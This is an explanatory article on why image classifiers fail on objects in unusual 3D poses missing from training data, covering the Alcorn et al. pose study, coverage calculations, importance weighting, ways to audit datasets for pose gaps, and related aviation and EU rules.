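# When training data lacks dimensions of the real task: object recognition in unfamiliar 3D poses and how to test for the gap

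## Object pose and the dimensions a training set leaves out

Object recognition is the task of naming the things in a picture. Developers usually use a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers that they fit to labelled photographs instead of writing rules by hand. Such a network can do very well on new photographs of the familiar sort and still fail on the same objects when they lie on their side or hang upside down, largely because the training photographs rarely show those poses. A real bus can end up on its roof, but people photograph buses standing on their wheels, from roughly head height. A large collection of bus pictures therefore varies a great deal in colour, weather and street but hardly at all in how the bus is tilted.

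The general problem is that some property of the world barely varies in the training data but varies freely in use. A robot arm trained on recordings from one fixed camera has this problem as soon as someone moves the camera. Orientation is convenient to study because three angles are enough to describe how an object is turned.

### Why the usual test misses the gap

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. Inception-v3, a Google network, chooses among the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. During training, a loss function scores each answer. The loss is close to zero when the network gives the right label a high probability and large when it does not. The training program repeatedly adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average loss. To check that the network hasn't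 just memorized its training images, developers measure its accuracy on images they set aside before training.

Testing on held-out images can detect memorising, but not omissions that the training and test images share. The two sets usually share every omission, because developers create them by shuffling one collection and splitting it. If the collection contains no overturned mugs, neither set does, and the test score estimates accuracy only on upright mugs. Adding test images from the same source makes that estimate more precise but still doesn't measure accuracy on overturned mugs.

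Torralba and Efros observed in 2011 that a car recogniser can do well on held-out images from its own data set and poorly on another's. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) repeats the comparison on large modern collections. Because these have no common set of labels, it compares losses on a surrogate task, contrastive learning, in which a network learns to match altered copies of the same picture. Of two networks, one trained on the collection CC and one on the collection YFCC, each had the lower loss on images from its own collection. On CC images, the CC network had a loss of 1.759 and the YFCC network 2.202. On YFCC images, the YFCC network had a loss of 1.761 and the CC network 1.971. These figures show that size alone has not made the collections interchangeable, but they do not convert into recognition errors or isolate pose from the many other ways in which collections differ.

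### Six numbers for a pose

An object's pose is its position and orientation relative to the camera. Three numbers give the position: how far the object is to the left or right, how far up or down, and how far away. Three angles give the orientation: yaw turns the object about the vertical axis, pitch tips it forward or back, and roll tilts it sideways. Each of these six is a degree of freedom, meaning an independent way the input can vary. Six are enough to describe the pose of a rigid object, but an object that changes shape, such as a scarf, needs many more. The canonical pose is the familiar, upright view in which people usually photograph an object. An unusual pose is one that is rare or absent in the training images of that kind of object.

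An in-plane rotation turns an object about the camera's line of sight, so the same side stays in view. If an upright mug in the middle of the frame has its handle to the right, a quarter turn clockwise moves the handle to the bottom, and turning the photograph itself would have the same effect on the mug's image. An out-of-plane rotation hides some surfaces and reveals others. If the mug tips toward the camera until its mouth faces the lens, the printed side disappears, the outline becomes a circle, and the inside comes into view. An image editor can produce every in-plane view from one upright photograph, but that photograph does not show the inside of the mug or its base. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) similarly point out that tests limited to turning and shifting flat images do not uncover the failures that appear when the object itself rotates, as with a flipped-over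 school bus.

The view determines which of the three angles rotates the object within the image plane. It is roll for a car facing the camera and pitch for a car seen from the side.

Even in-plane rotation, a milder change than rotation in depth, can cause recognition to fail. *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017) describes a test in which an operator turned mugs and soap dispensers at constant speed in front of a robot's camera, always keeping the same face visible. A network trained on ImageNet failed at regular intervals, whenever the object was no longer vertical. The researchers attributed this to ImageNet's images, in which these objects mostly stand on tables. The observation was qualitative, and networks have changed a good deal since.

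Many data sets record an object's orientation in terms of the camera's viewpoint. Azimuth is the horizontal angle from which the camera views the object. In the convention of *Object-Uni* (2026), 0° is the front and 90° is the right-hand side. Elevation is the camera's angle above or below the horizontal, and in-plane rotation is 0° when the object appears upright. Apart from background and lighting, walking a camera around a parked car gives the same views as turning the car on a turntable, so changing the azimuth is equivalent to changing the car's yaw.

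With these terms the formation of an image fits on one line:

x = R(w, s)

Here x is the image, w is the pose, and s is everything else that affects the picture, including the object's shape and surface, the background, the lighting and the camera's settings. R turns w and s into pixels. In a photograph, R is the physics of light and lens. Synthetic images use a renderer as R, which is software that computes a picture from a 3D model, a pose, lighting and a camera position. The notation adapts that of Alcorn and colleagues, who varied the six pose numbers and held the rest fixed.

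A photograph collection covers s widely, with thousands of mugs in thousands of kitchens, but covers only a thin part of the six-dimensional space of w. *Objaverse* (2022) gives the example of a television, which few people would photograph from the floor behind it. In the three sets of car and aircraft photographs that *Improving Annotation for 3D Pose Dataset of Fine-Grained Object Categories* (2018) annotated, azimuth spans the full 360°, but elevation and in-plane rotation cluster near 0° because people usually take such pictures from the ground. Distance also varies little, because the images were cropped to a standard size before annotation.

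The poses that are rare in training data differ by object category, so a description of pose coverage that is right for one category can be wrong for another. *Attribute Descent* (2022) estimated viewpoints in a benchmark of everyday categories and found that aeroplanes, cars and buses usually stay within 30° of upright in the image, whereas knives and skateboards often appear at a slant. Newer collections built from video can cover a broader range of poses. *Every9D-22M* (2026) reports only a slight bias toward frontal and mildly raised views, which it attributes to how objects normally rest, such as bicycles upright and books with the cover facing up.

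### Rare poses and missing poses

A pose w occurs with frequency p_train(w) in training and p_deploy(w) in use. These frequencies can differ in two ways, which need different remedies.

The milder difference is a shift in frequencies. Suppose 99% of the training images show upright mugs and 1% show mugs lying down, while a dishwashing robot sees the two equally often. The developer can correct for this with importance weighting, which multiplies the loss on each training image by p_deploy/p_train, the pose's frequency in deployment divided by its frequency in training. The weight is 0.5/0.01 = 50 for a lying mug and 0.5/0.99, or about 0.51, for an upright one. Multiplying p_train by this ratio gives p_deploy, so the weighted average loss over the training images equals, in expectation, the unweighted average over the robot's images, provided that lying mugs look alike in both places. *Learning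 under Target Shift* (2026) credits the method to Shimodaira in 2000 and still describes it as a widely adopted strategy.

Now suppose the collection contains no lying mugs and could not have contained any, because every picture comes from a shop catalogue. The weight becomes 0.5/0, which is undefined, and there is no image to attach it to. Lying mugs are outside the training support, the set of inputs that the training process could have produced at all. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*, work out what follows. If the training support contains the deployment's support, the weighted loss equals the true deployment loss for every classifier. If part of the deployment falls outside, then

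deployment loss = weighted training loss + loss on the missing part

and the last term never enters the calculation. Because the loss function in their proof is always positive, the weighted figure is too low for every classifier, however good or bad. A developer who trusts it will see a small number and have no sign that anything is absent.

Fang and colleagues illustrate this with points of two colours in a grid of four squares. The training data came from the left two squares and the test data came from all four. Importance weighting worked well in one arrangement, apparently because the boundary happened to carry over into the unseen squares, but failed completely in another. Their own method performed well in both, but it needed labelled points from the unseen squares (one in each was enough for this toy problem).

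Between rare and missing there is no sharp practical border. If one training image in 100,000 shows a mug upside down and a fifth of the deployment does, that image gets a weight of 20,000, and the result depends on a handful of pictures. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that weights can diverge where the training density is small, and replaces the ratio with

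p_deploy / (α p_deploy + (1 − α) p_train)

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. For any α above zero this cannot exceed 1/α, so it stays finite even where p_train is zero. The cap cures the arithmetic, though a region without images still contributes nothing to training. Nor will a standard statistical test settle which situation a developer is in: according to Fang and colleagues, existing tests that detect a change in distribution are poor at telling whether the support has changed as well.

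### Same scores, different classifiers

Training data that leaves out some poses doesn't determine how a classifier will behave on them. Let f be a classifier that names mugs correctly in every pose. Let g give the same answers as f when the mug is within 10° of upright, and answer "bucket" otherwise. On a collection of upright mugs, f and g have the same training loss and test accuracy, so no further training or testing on that collection can favour one over the other. Real networks differ in less contrived ways. For example, two networks may both recognize upright mugs, though one relies on a handle beside a vertical wall and the other on the curve of the handle wherever it appears.

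The effect is common in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) found, in fields from medical imaging to language processing, that one training procedure can produce many predictors that score equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment. The paper treats this ambiguity as separate from a structural mismatch between training and use. When poses are missing from the training set, the two occur together, because the mismatch removes the images that would have distinguished f from g. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (2025) states that prediction outside the training support is an ill-posed problem without some assumption about how data outside the support relates to data inside it.

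### How much an upright collection covers

Coverage is the share of the range of variation in deployment that a data set contains. It can be computed for orientation. Suppose a collection shows cars at every yaw, but always with pitch and roll within 10° of upright, similar to the annotated car photographs above.

The correct way to measure what fraction of orientations a range of angles covers is the uniform measure on rotations, or Haar measure, which gives a set of orientations the same size however one turns the whole set. Livnat, Bilevich and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Motion Planning for Tight Assemblies*, give its density as cos(pitch)/(8π²), with yaw and roll running from −180° to 180° and pitch from −90° to 90°. Multiplying the fractions of each angle's range, 20/180 for pitch and 20/360 for roll, gives 0.62%, which is wrong because equal steps in the angles are not equal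 amounts of orientation. When a car stands on its nose, for example, yaw and roll turn it about the same axis, so many pairs of values describe one orientation and the multiplication counts it many times.

The share then follows in four steps, with angles in radians:

- Yaw is unrestricted and contributes 2π.
- Pitch contributes the integral of the cosine from −10° to 10°, which is 2 sin 10° = 0.347.
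- Roll contributes its width, 20° = 0.349.
- The product, divided by 8π², is (2 sin 10° × 0.349)/(4π) = 0.0096, or about 0.96% of all orientations.

When yaw is free, only the direction of "up" relative to the car matters. The possible directions form a sphere of area 4π, and the training images fill a patch on it that is 20° high and 20° wide. The same formula holds for azimuth, elevation and in-plane rotation. Looser limits still leave out most of the sphere. Allowing up to 20° of tilt in each direction covers 3.8% of it, 30° covers 8.3%, and 45° covers under 18%.

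The uniform measure suits an object that can appear in any orientation, such as a part tumbling in a bin. A camera over a car park records almost only upright cars, so the same collection may cover nearly every pose that occurs there. In that case, the calculation should use p_deploy instead of the uniform measure.

Even where the uniform measure is right, a network with 0.96% coverage can be more than 0.96% accurate. A plain ball looks the same in every orientation, so one view covers them all. Networks also generalise, and they must, because no new photograph matches an old one pixel for pixel. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) reports the view that with many input dimensions, most test points already lie outside the region enclosed by the training points, and that a model's behaviour there depends strongly on its structure. *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023) points out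 that a model for 3D point clouds can make accurate predictions in unseen orientations if its designers build in the rule that a rotated input gives a correspondingly rotated output. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) gives evidence that prior training on other data can also help. An ordinary photograph classifier has no 3D rotation rule built in, and the one that Alcorn and colleagues tested failed on most poses, though networks recognise some unseen poses more readily than others.

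## A classifier tested over the whole range of poses

Alcorn and colleagues released their study in 2018 and presented it the next year at the computer-vision conference CVPR. They asked how much of an object's possible range of poses a classifier can handle if it easily recognises the object in its canonical pose. They mainly tested Inception-v3, which is now old, and later networks do better. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) reports a drop in accuracy of only 14.5% for the best of the 38 networks it tested. The older study is still a useful example because it varied all six pose numbers at once and published a result for every object, so readers can check which results make up the headline figure.

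### How the test worked

The researchers bought about 100 3D models from online marketplaces and kept 30, each depicting a type of object with its own ImageNet label. Most were vehicles, such as a school bus and a fire engine, and the rest were things a driver might see near a road, including a traffic light, a park bench and a German shepherd. Each model is a mesh of triangles, 9,908 on average, covered with an image of the object's surface called a texture. They avoided free public collections because most of those models had textures too poor for realistic images.

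A network might fail on a rendered image simply because the image looks artificial. To check for this, the researchers rendered each of the 30 objects upright at three distances and 12 yaw angles, making 1,080 images. Inception-v3 ranked the correct label first for 83.23% of them, compared with 77.45% of ImageNet photographs, so rendering alone did not prevent recognition. The comparison can't show much more than that, because the researchers had chosen the objects partly because Inception-v3 recognised them easily, while the 77.45% covers all 1,000 labels. The check also used a white background and a different renderer from the main experiment, so it is not an exact baseline for it.

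For the main experiment, they put each object on a plain background in the average colour of ImageNet's images, since a classifier can sometimes guess a label from the scenery. A program then drew poses at random:

- Yaw, pitch and roll could each take any value in the full circle, with equal probability.
- Depth could take any value in a range 28 units long.
- The horizontal and vertical positions could each take any value between −s and s, where s = d · tan(8.213°). Here d is the distance from the camera and 8.213° is half the camera's angle of view, so the object's centre always stayed in the frame, although its edges might not.

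The program drew a million poses for each object under each of three lighting levels, or 90 million images in total.

### What Inception-v3 got wrong

Inception-v3 correctly labelled 3.09% of the images of the median object. Accuracy ranged from 0.29% for the jeep to 49.88% for the umbrella, with the school bus at 3.48% and the street sign at 26.32%. The eight objects that scored below 1% were all vehicles.

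In *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*, published on the research site of Adobe, where one of the researchers worked, Kunz (2019) wrote that the network misclassified objects in 97% of their poses overall. That figure is actually the error rate for the median object. The mean of the 30 published accuracies is 7.1%, and because every object had the same number of images, the error rate over all the images was about 93%.

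Across the 30 objects, the wrong answers included 990 of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, and 132 of those labels appeared for every object. With three million images per object, even a very rare mistake has a good chance of appearing, so the 990 figure shows the range of errors but not how often each occurred.

Errors to which the classifier assigned a probability of 0.7 or more were spread almost evenly over the range of each pose parameter. Correct answers clustered around certain angles and at short distances. Lighting made less difference. For the median object, accuracy under the best and worst lighting differed by 2.29 percentage points, which is large relative to the median accuracy of 3.09%, but no lighting level made the typical object easy to recognise.

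### Changing one parameter at a time

Alcorn and colleagues also measured how easily a change in pose makes a correct label wrong. For each object, they picked 100 random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly. They then resampled one of the six parameters 100 times while holding the other five fixed, counted the errors, and noted the smallest change that produced one. The table gives their medians across objects.

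| Parameter changed | Share of changes that caused an error | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Up or down | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance | 81% | 5.4% of the area of the box around the object |
| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

Yaw was the least damaging of the three rotations, as expected if the training photographs show vehicles from every side but nearly always upright.

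The error rates in the middle column come from changes of any size, so the 83% error rate for pitch is for objects tipped to any angle, not for small tilts.

The 8.02° figure means that, for a typical object, about half the starting poses had at least one error within roughly 8° of pitch. Other tilts of the same size may have left the network's classification unchanged. The starting poses were random poses that the network got right, and some were probably already near the limit of what it could recognise. The result therefore does not mean that an upright bus becomes unrecognisable when it tips by 8°. But 100 random angles leave gaps averaging 3.6° around the circle, so a finer search might have found errors even closer to the starting pose.

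### Errors that other networks share

Other networks shared many of Inception-v3's failures. For each object, the researchers took 1,350 images that Inception-v3 had mislabelled with a confidence of at least 0.9 and showed them to AlexNet and ResNet-50, two other classifiers trained on ImageNet. The median error rates were 99.9% for AlexNet and 99.4% for ResNet-50.

AlexNet's error rate on poses that had fooled Inception-v3 is weak evidence of shared weaknesses, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of randomly chosen poses of the same objects, which left almost no room for an increase. The particular wrong labels are more informative. AlexNet gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in 10.1% of its errors, and ResNet-50 did so in 27.7%. If two networks picked evenly and independently among the 999 wrong labels, they would agree about 0.1% of the time. Real errors favour some labels, so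 chance agreement would be higher, but probably still well below 27.7%. Shared training data is a natural explanation, since networks that learn from the same photographs can pick up the same misleading associations between outlines and labels.

The test on YOLOv3 had a better control. YOLOv3 is an object detector, a network that draws boxes around the objects in an image and labels each box. Its training images came from MS COCO, a separate collection with only 80 labels. The researchers used the 13 objects that had a label in both collections and that YOLOv3 recognised well in ordinary views:

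- On upright views at different yaw angles, YOLOv3 was right 93.80% of the time.
- On random poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and confidently, it was right 81.03% of the time.
- On random poses that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, it was right 24.50% of the time, which is the source of the reported 75.5% transfer rate.

YOLOv3's error rate was thus about four times as high on the poses that Inception-v3 mislabelled as on those it labelled correctly. Some of Inception-v3's errors might be near misses, because ImageNet has separate labels for minivans, minibuses, police vans and beach wagons. YOLOv3 uses coarser labels, and the correct ones were simply "truck" for the moving van and "bus" for the school bus, but it produced them for just 1.11% and 0.30% of the mislabelled poses respectively. Confusion between similar vehicles is therefore unlikely to explain most of the failures.

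Datasets with different photographs can still leave out the same poses. Alcorn and colleagues point out that people took the pictures in both ImageNet and MS COCO, so both reflect what people find worth photographing. However, failures that transfer between networks don't prove that missing training views are the cause. A bus seen from below shows few of the features that distinguish it from other large vehicles, and a pose that is hard for this reason would be hard for any network.

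### Missing poses or fragile networks

The researchers gave two possible explanations for the transfer results, and both could be true. One is that the training images omit uncommon poses. The other is that the networks can fail when a familiar pose changes slightly.

To test whether the misclassified poses were missing from ImageNet, the researchers took a sample of failures and searched the roughly 1,300 training photographs of each kind of object for the five most similar to each failure. None of the retrieved photographs looked like the misclassified image. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the search measured similarity with AlexNet's internal features. AlexNet fails on nearly all such poses, so the search might have missed a matching photograph.

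There is also good evidence that networks are fragile. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved or resized ImageNet pictures by a single pixel and found that the most probable label could change for as many as 30% of them. In one set of networks, a one-pixel shift changed the top label about 6% of the time for normal crops, but 18% to 20% of the time for small pictures surrounded by black. Azulay and Weiss conclude that networks learn to ignore small shifts only in images much like their training images. If so, part of the fragility comes from what the training set leaves out.

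Missing data can't explain all of these errors, though. In *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021) trained networks on about half a million rendered images, with camera positions drawn evenly from all around the objects. A search program then started from views that one network, ResNet18, labelled correctly and moved the camera to look for errors. It found one in 71% of cases, after moving the camera by an average of 1.83% of its range. Madan and colleagues take this as evidence against theories that such errors come from a difference between training and test data.

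That conclusion fits errors close to recognised views better than Inception-v3's failures over most of the pose range. The ResNet trained on evenly spread views correctly classified 75% of new random views of its training objects and 70% for unfamiliar objects. It had only 11 categories, so these scores are not comparable with Inception-v3's 3.09%. But its errors showed no clear pattern across camera positions or tilts, whereas Inception-v3's correct answers clustered in a few regions. Together, the two studies suggest that Inception-v3 almost always fails in large regions of the pose range because its training data lacked those poses, and that fragility adds errors in the regions it otherwise handles.

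### What the 3.09% measures

The error rate in deployment weights each pose w by how often it occurs there, p_deploy(w), but the study weighted poses by how often its random sampler drew them. No camera on a road or in a warehouse would record that mix of poses, and the sampler's settings largely determine how low the score can go.

Upright poses were very rare in the sample. The chance that pitch and roll both fall within 10° of zero is (20/360)², or 0.31%. An object is also upright, facing the other way, when pitch and roll are both near 180°, which doubles the chance to 0.62%. Multiplying shares of the angles is correct here because the program drew each angle evenly, though it gave the wrong answer for the uniform measure on rotations. A network that recognised every object within 10° of upright, at every distance, and nothing else would therefore score 0.62%. With a limit of 30° it would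 score 5.6%, and with a limit of about 22° it would score 3.1%, close to the reported median. A network that handles upright objects well and most others badly should therefore get a low score.

Drawing the angles evenly also favours some orientations over others. A third of the samples had a pitch within 30° of straight up or straight down, whereas the share would be 13% if all orientations were equally likely. The study's figure is therefore not quite an average over all orientations either, though it may be close.

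Distance lowered the score further. The researchers matched their second renderer's set-up to this one and placed objects between 2 and 30 units from the camera. The check on ordinary views used distances of 4, 6 and 8. If the main experiment used the same scale as the second renderer, about 79% of its samples placed the object farther away than any view in the check. At 30 units, an object is a fifth as wide in the image as it is at 6. At 2 units, it can overflow the frame. Abbas and Deny later confirmed on other networks that combining rotation with changes in size lowers accuracy more than rotation alone.

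Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. The researchers repeated the random sampling with three soccer balls, a volleyball and a ping-pong ball. Inception-v3 mislabelled the soccer balls in only 4%, 4% and 5% of the images. Rotation barely changes how a soccer ball looks, but its distance and position varied as much as the bus's did. The error rates were 47% for the volleyball and 48% for the ping-pong ball, though many of these mistakes were reasonable, such as "golf ball" for the ping-pong ball. The soccer balls may have been easy because of their distinctive pattern, or because ImageNet shows them in more varied ways; Alcorn and colleagues leave that open.

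Not every sampled view is a fair test, either. People might not recognise a van seen from directly below, or a distant phone seen edge-on, and the study has no human score for its random poses. But Ollikka and Abbas (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found that people are generally very good at recognising objects in unusual poses, so they would probably recognise most of the objects that the classifier got wrong.

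In *Catastrophic Child's Play*, Ho, Leung and colleagues flew a drone around 460 real objects and photographed each from eight angles. They showed people pairs of photographs for 750 milliseconds each, and used only pairs that people judged to show the same object. Three networks trained on ImageNet pictures averaged 73.7% when the second photograph differed only by slight camera shake, and 47.2% when it came from a different angle. This drop is serious, but far smaller than the fall from 83.23% to 3.09%. The drone circled the objects, which were never turned over, so the test covers a much narrower range of poses.

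A developer can combine such figures to estimate the error rate for a particular use. In the study by Alcorn and colleagues, the error rate was 17% on ordinary views and 93% on random poses. If 1% of the objects a camera sees are in random poses, the overall error rate is 0.99 × 17% + 0.01 × 93%, or about 18%. If half of them are, it is 55%. These estimates are rough because the two rates come from different backgrounds and renderers, but they show why the same network might be adequate over a car park and useless at a scrapyard, where more of the objects lie in unusual poses.

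### Checks against real photographs

Alcorn and colleagues ran several comparisons to test whether the failures also occur outside the renderer. In the first, they rendered 3D models to match photographs of real objects, using the same poses and backgrounds. Inception-v3's most probable label was the same for the photograph and the render in 71.43% of 56 pairs, so the renders were a reasonable but imperfect substitute for photographs.

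They also collected 150 internet photographs that Inception-v3 had mislabelled, five for each of the 30 objects, and reproduced the poses with their 3D models. The network also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders based on photographs of unusual views. This agreement is weak evidence that the renders are realistic, because the network mislabels most renders in unusual poses anyway. It correctly labelled about 45% of the renders based on photographs that looked like ordinary ImageNet pictures. In those cases the 3D models were easier to recognise than the real objects, so the renders do not seem to have exaggerated the problem.

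In the most direct check, which needed no 3D models, the researchers filmed a mobile phone, a pair of jeans, a street sign and an umbrella from odd angles. Inception-v3 recognised all four in canonical poses but mislabelled them in other frames of the same videos. This shows that the failure can occur with ordinary objects and an ordinary camera. We can't estimate how often it occurs from these frames, because the researchers selected ones that the classifier had mislabelled, just as they had for the 150 photographs.

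### Confidence as a warning

Inception-v3 tended to assign lower probabilities to its wrong answers than to its correct ones, so a developer might try to catch these errors by rejecting low-probability answers. When the researchers took the median probability for each object and then the median across objects, the result was 0.41 for correct answers and 0.21 for errors.

That difference is too small to make a threshold safe. The network has no label for an unfamiliar view, and its 1,000 probabilities must add up to 1, so it can give a wrong label a high probability even when the image resembles nothing in its training set. Counting only errors with a probability of 0.7 or more, the researchers still found 797 different wrong labels, with a median of 240 per object. Before they retrained AlexNet on the failed poses, its median rate of these confident errors was 87.8% on random poses of the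 30 objects.

A threshold that works on ordinary views can also fail on random poses just because errors are much more common there. Suppose it accepts half of all correct answers and 5% of all wrong ones. Of 1,000 ordinary views with 83% accuracy, it accepts 415 correct answers and about 9 wrong ones, so 2% of the accepted answers are wrong. Of 1,000 random poses with 3% accuracy, it accepts 15 correct answers and about 49 wrong ones, so 76% are wrong. The threshold separates right from wrong answers equally well in both cases, but a developer who tested it only on ordinary views would expect 2% of the accepted answers to be wrong on random poses too.

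## Comparing the training data with the conditions of use

A developer can find many missing poses before running the model by comparing the training images with the conditions of use. The developer lists the factors that vary in use, measures the training data on each factor, checks combinations of factors, and ranks the gaps. Networks recognise some poses that were absent from their training data, so a gap is a reason to test the model on that pose, not proof that it fails there.

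### Listing what can vary in use

The list begins with the six pose numbers. It also needs the lens, the lighting, the background, the shape of the object and occlusion, which means that something else hides part of the object. Each factor needs a range, and each range needs a source. For the dishwashing robot, the list for mugs might look like this (the figures are invented):

| Factor | Range in use | Source |
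|---|---|---|
| Orientation | Any, but mostly upright, upside down or on the side | Physics: how mugs come to rest and lean in a rack |
| Distance | 0.4 to 1.2 m | Positions of the camera and the tray |
| Lens | One type, 70° field of view | Data sheet |
| Lighting | Lamps, daylight, steam | Logs from the kitchen |
| Occlusion | Up to 80% of the mug hidden | Logs from the kitchen |
| Background | Steel, plastic racks, other dishes | Logs from the kitchen |
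| Shape | With or without a handle, stacked, broken | Purchase and breakage records |

Logs only cover what has already happened where someone was recording. Incident records can add factors that nobody thought to list.

One such incident happened in Phoenix on 11 December 2023. A driverless Waymo car hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), both collisions happened at low relative speed and injured nobody. The recall covered the software of 444 vehicles.

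The recall report describes the defect as a wrong prediction of the towed vehicle's motion and lists the cause as "NR" (not reported). In a public account, Waymo (2024) attributed the wrong prediction to the "persistent orientation mismatch" between the two vehicles. Neither document mentions a failure to recognise the pickup or a gap in the training data, so the incident is not evidence of either.

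A list of factors can be incomplete. The six pose numbers describe how a vehicle is turned relative to the camera, but not the angle between the direction it faces and the direction it moves. Vehicles seen from the front and vehicles moving away are both common, but a vehicle seen from the front while moving away is rare. A developer who lists only pose would not think to look for this combination.

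### The operational design domain and the rules on data

The finished list can go into the system's operational design domain, the stated conditions for using it. A condition such as "mugs in any orientation, 0.4 to 1.2 m from the camera" is specific enough to check against a data set, unlike "mugs on a tray".

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) requires developers to define this domain for the part of the system that contains the trained model, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). The definition must cover the conditions in which that part has to work as expected, and it guides how developers select, collect and prepare the data. But *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) points out that EASA specifies properties of the domain without prescribing a format or method,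 so developers have to choose their own factors and bins.

EASA's current proposal, NPA 2025-07, is a notice of proposed amendment, a draft for comment that does not by itself bind developers. EASA published it on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* describes a three-month consultation and a second proposal, planned for 2026, that would add the framework to the rules for each area of aviation.

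The international standard ISO 21448 (2022) covers road-vehicle hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as designed but does not recognise an overturned lorry. Developers who follow it must look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, including ones they do not yet know about, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets no minimum coverage for a data set. It is voluntary, so it has no legal date of application, but a customer or regulator can demand compliance.

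Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the setting in which people will use the system, and developers must identify gaps that prevent compliance. They must also examine the data for biases likely to affect health and safety, a duty quoted in an EASA presentation. The Act does not mention pose, but a dataset of only upright mugs is hard to call representative if the system will handle mugs in any orientation.

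These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act itself lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. A mug-sorting robot may fall under neither category. Aircraft and road vehicles get their requirements through separate sector rules, which is why EASA is writing its own.

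### Measuring the training data

The most direct way to measure pose is to have people label it. For *ImageNet3D*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024) had 30 annotators record the position, azimuth, elevation and in-plane rotation of more than 86,000 objects from 200 ImageNet categories. *Convolutional Models for Joint Object Categorization and Pose Estimation* (2015) describes an older set, PASCAL3D+, which covers 12 categories of rigid objects. A developer whose network was trained on ImageNet can use such labels to estimate which poses the training images contained, but some patterns in the labels come from the annotation rules. Ma and colleagues give every bottle an azimuth of zero and assume that every table faces the camera, because the alternatives look the same. A histogram of bottle azimuths would therefore show an extreme bias that the images don't have.

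Older labels may also be inaccurate. Ma and colleagues asked evaluators to compare the team's new labels with those of an earlier set, ObjectNet3D, for 50 images in each of 16 categories. The evaluators preferred the new labels in 73.25% of cases.

Labelling a random sample takes less work than labelling everything, but a sample can miss rare poses. If a share p of the collection has a certain pose, the chance that a sample of n images contains none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A developer who finds no upside-down mugs in 10,000 sampled images can be 95% confident only that they make up less than 0.03% of the collection, which could still be 300 images in a collection of a million mug images.

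An automatic pose estimator can process the whole collection, but its mistakes can put images in bins that should be empty. *Orient Anything* (2024) reports that its estimator recognised the horizontal direction of objects in ordinary photographs with over 80% accuracy for most categories with a clear front. It did worse on small objects and on those whose front and back look alike. Suppose 7,000 mugs all face the camera, and an estimator that is right 80% of the time spreads its errors evenly over the seven other yaw bins. It will place 200 mugs in each of them, and the collection will seem to show mugs from every side. Someone should look at the images in every thinly filled bin before counting it as covered.

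Orientation estimators are also less reliable on categories missing from their training data. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, a network estimated orientation to within 30° for 53.6% of images when it had trained on the categories shown, and for 37.1% when it had not. These were baseline models from 2024, and newer estimators may do better.

A third method starts from the poses instead of the photographs. The developer renders the object once for each pose of interest, uses a network's internal features to find the most similar training images, and looks at them. As in Alcorn and colleagues' search of ImageNet, the features may match unusual poses badly. The developer can test this by adding a few real photographs of the object in known unusual poses to the images being searched and seeing whether the search finds them.

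People who buy a model often cannot see its training data. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) offer a partial substitute that needs only the model's features. They called a view unstable if it was among the 3% whose features changed most when the camera moved slightly. They trained a simple classifier to recognise unstable views from the features of a single image. Across nine vision models, its accuracy was 82% to 97% on rendered household products and 72% to 77% on frames from real videos.

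Some of the unstable views were accidental viewpoints, in which the camera lines up with the object so that its shape disappears, as when a painting is edge-on. The others were mostly uncommon orientations. On the rendered products, CLIP, a model that matches images with text, had the correct label among its top five choices for 69% of stable views, 43% of uncommon ones and 3% of accidental ones. The researchers separated the two kinds of unstable view by clustering the features and inspecting examples, without consulting the training data, so an "uncommon" view is only a suspected gap in that data. The nine models also disagreed about which views were uncommon. On average, two models agreed on only 12% of the views that either one flagged, so a list made with one model is a poor guide to another.

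### Pose bias in real collections

*Improving Annotation for 3D Pose Dataset of Fine-Grained Object Categories* reports quite different distributions of azimuth (yaw) across its three sets of car and aircraft photographs. Merging the sets would fill some of the gaps in yaw but add little variation in tilt, which all three lack.

Photographers can favour one side of an object as well as an upright pose. When Ma and colleagues built ImageNet3D, they left out categories such as oscilloscopes, which people nearly always photograph from the front. This made sense for a data set about estimating pose, but it means ImageNet3D probably understates the bias in ImageNet as a whole. *Ultimate3D* (He, Song and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the image collections behind current vision-language training data as mostly front views.

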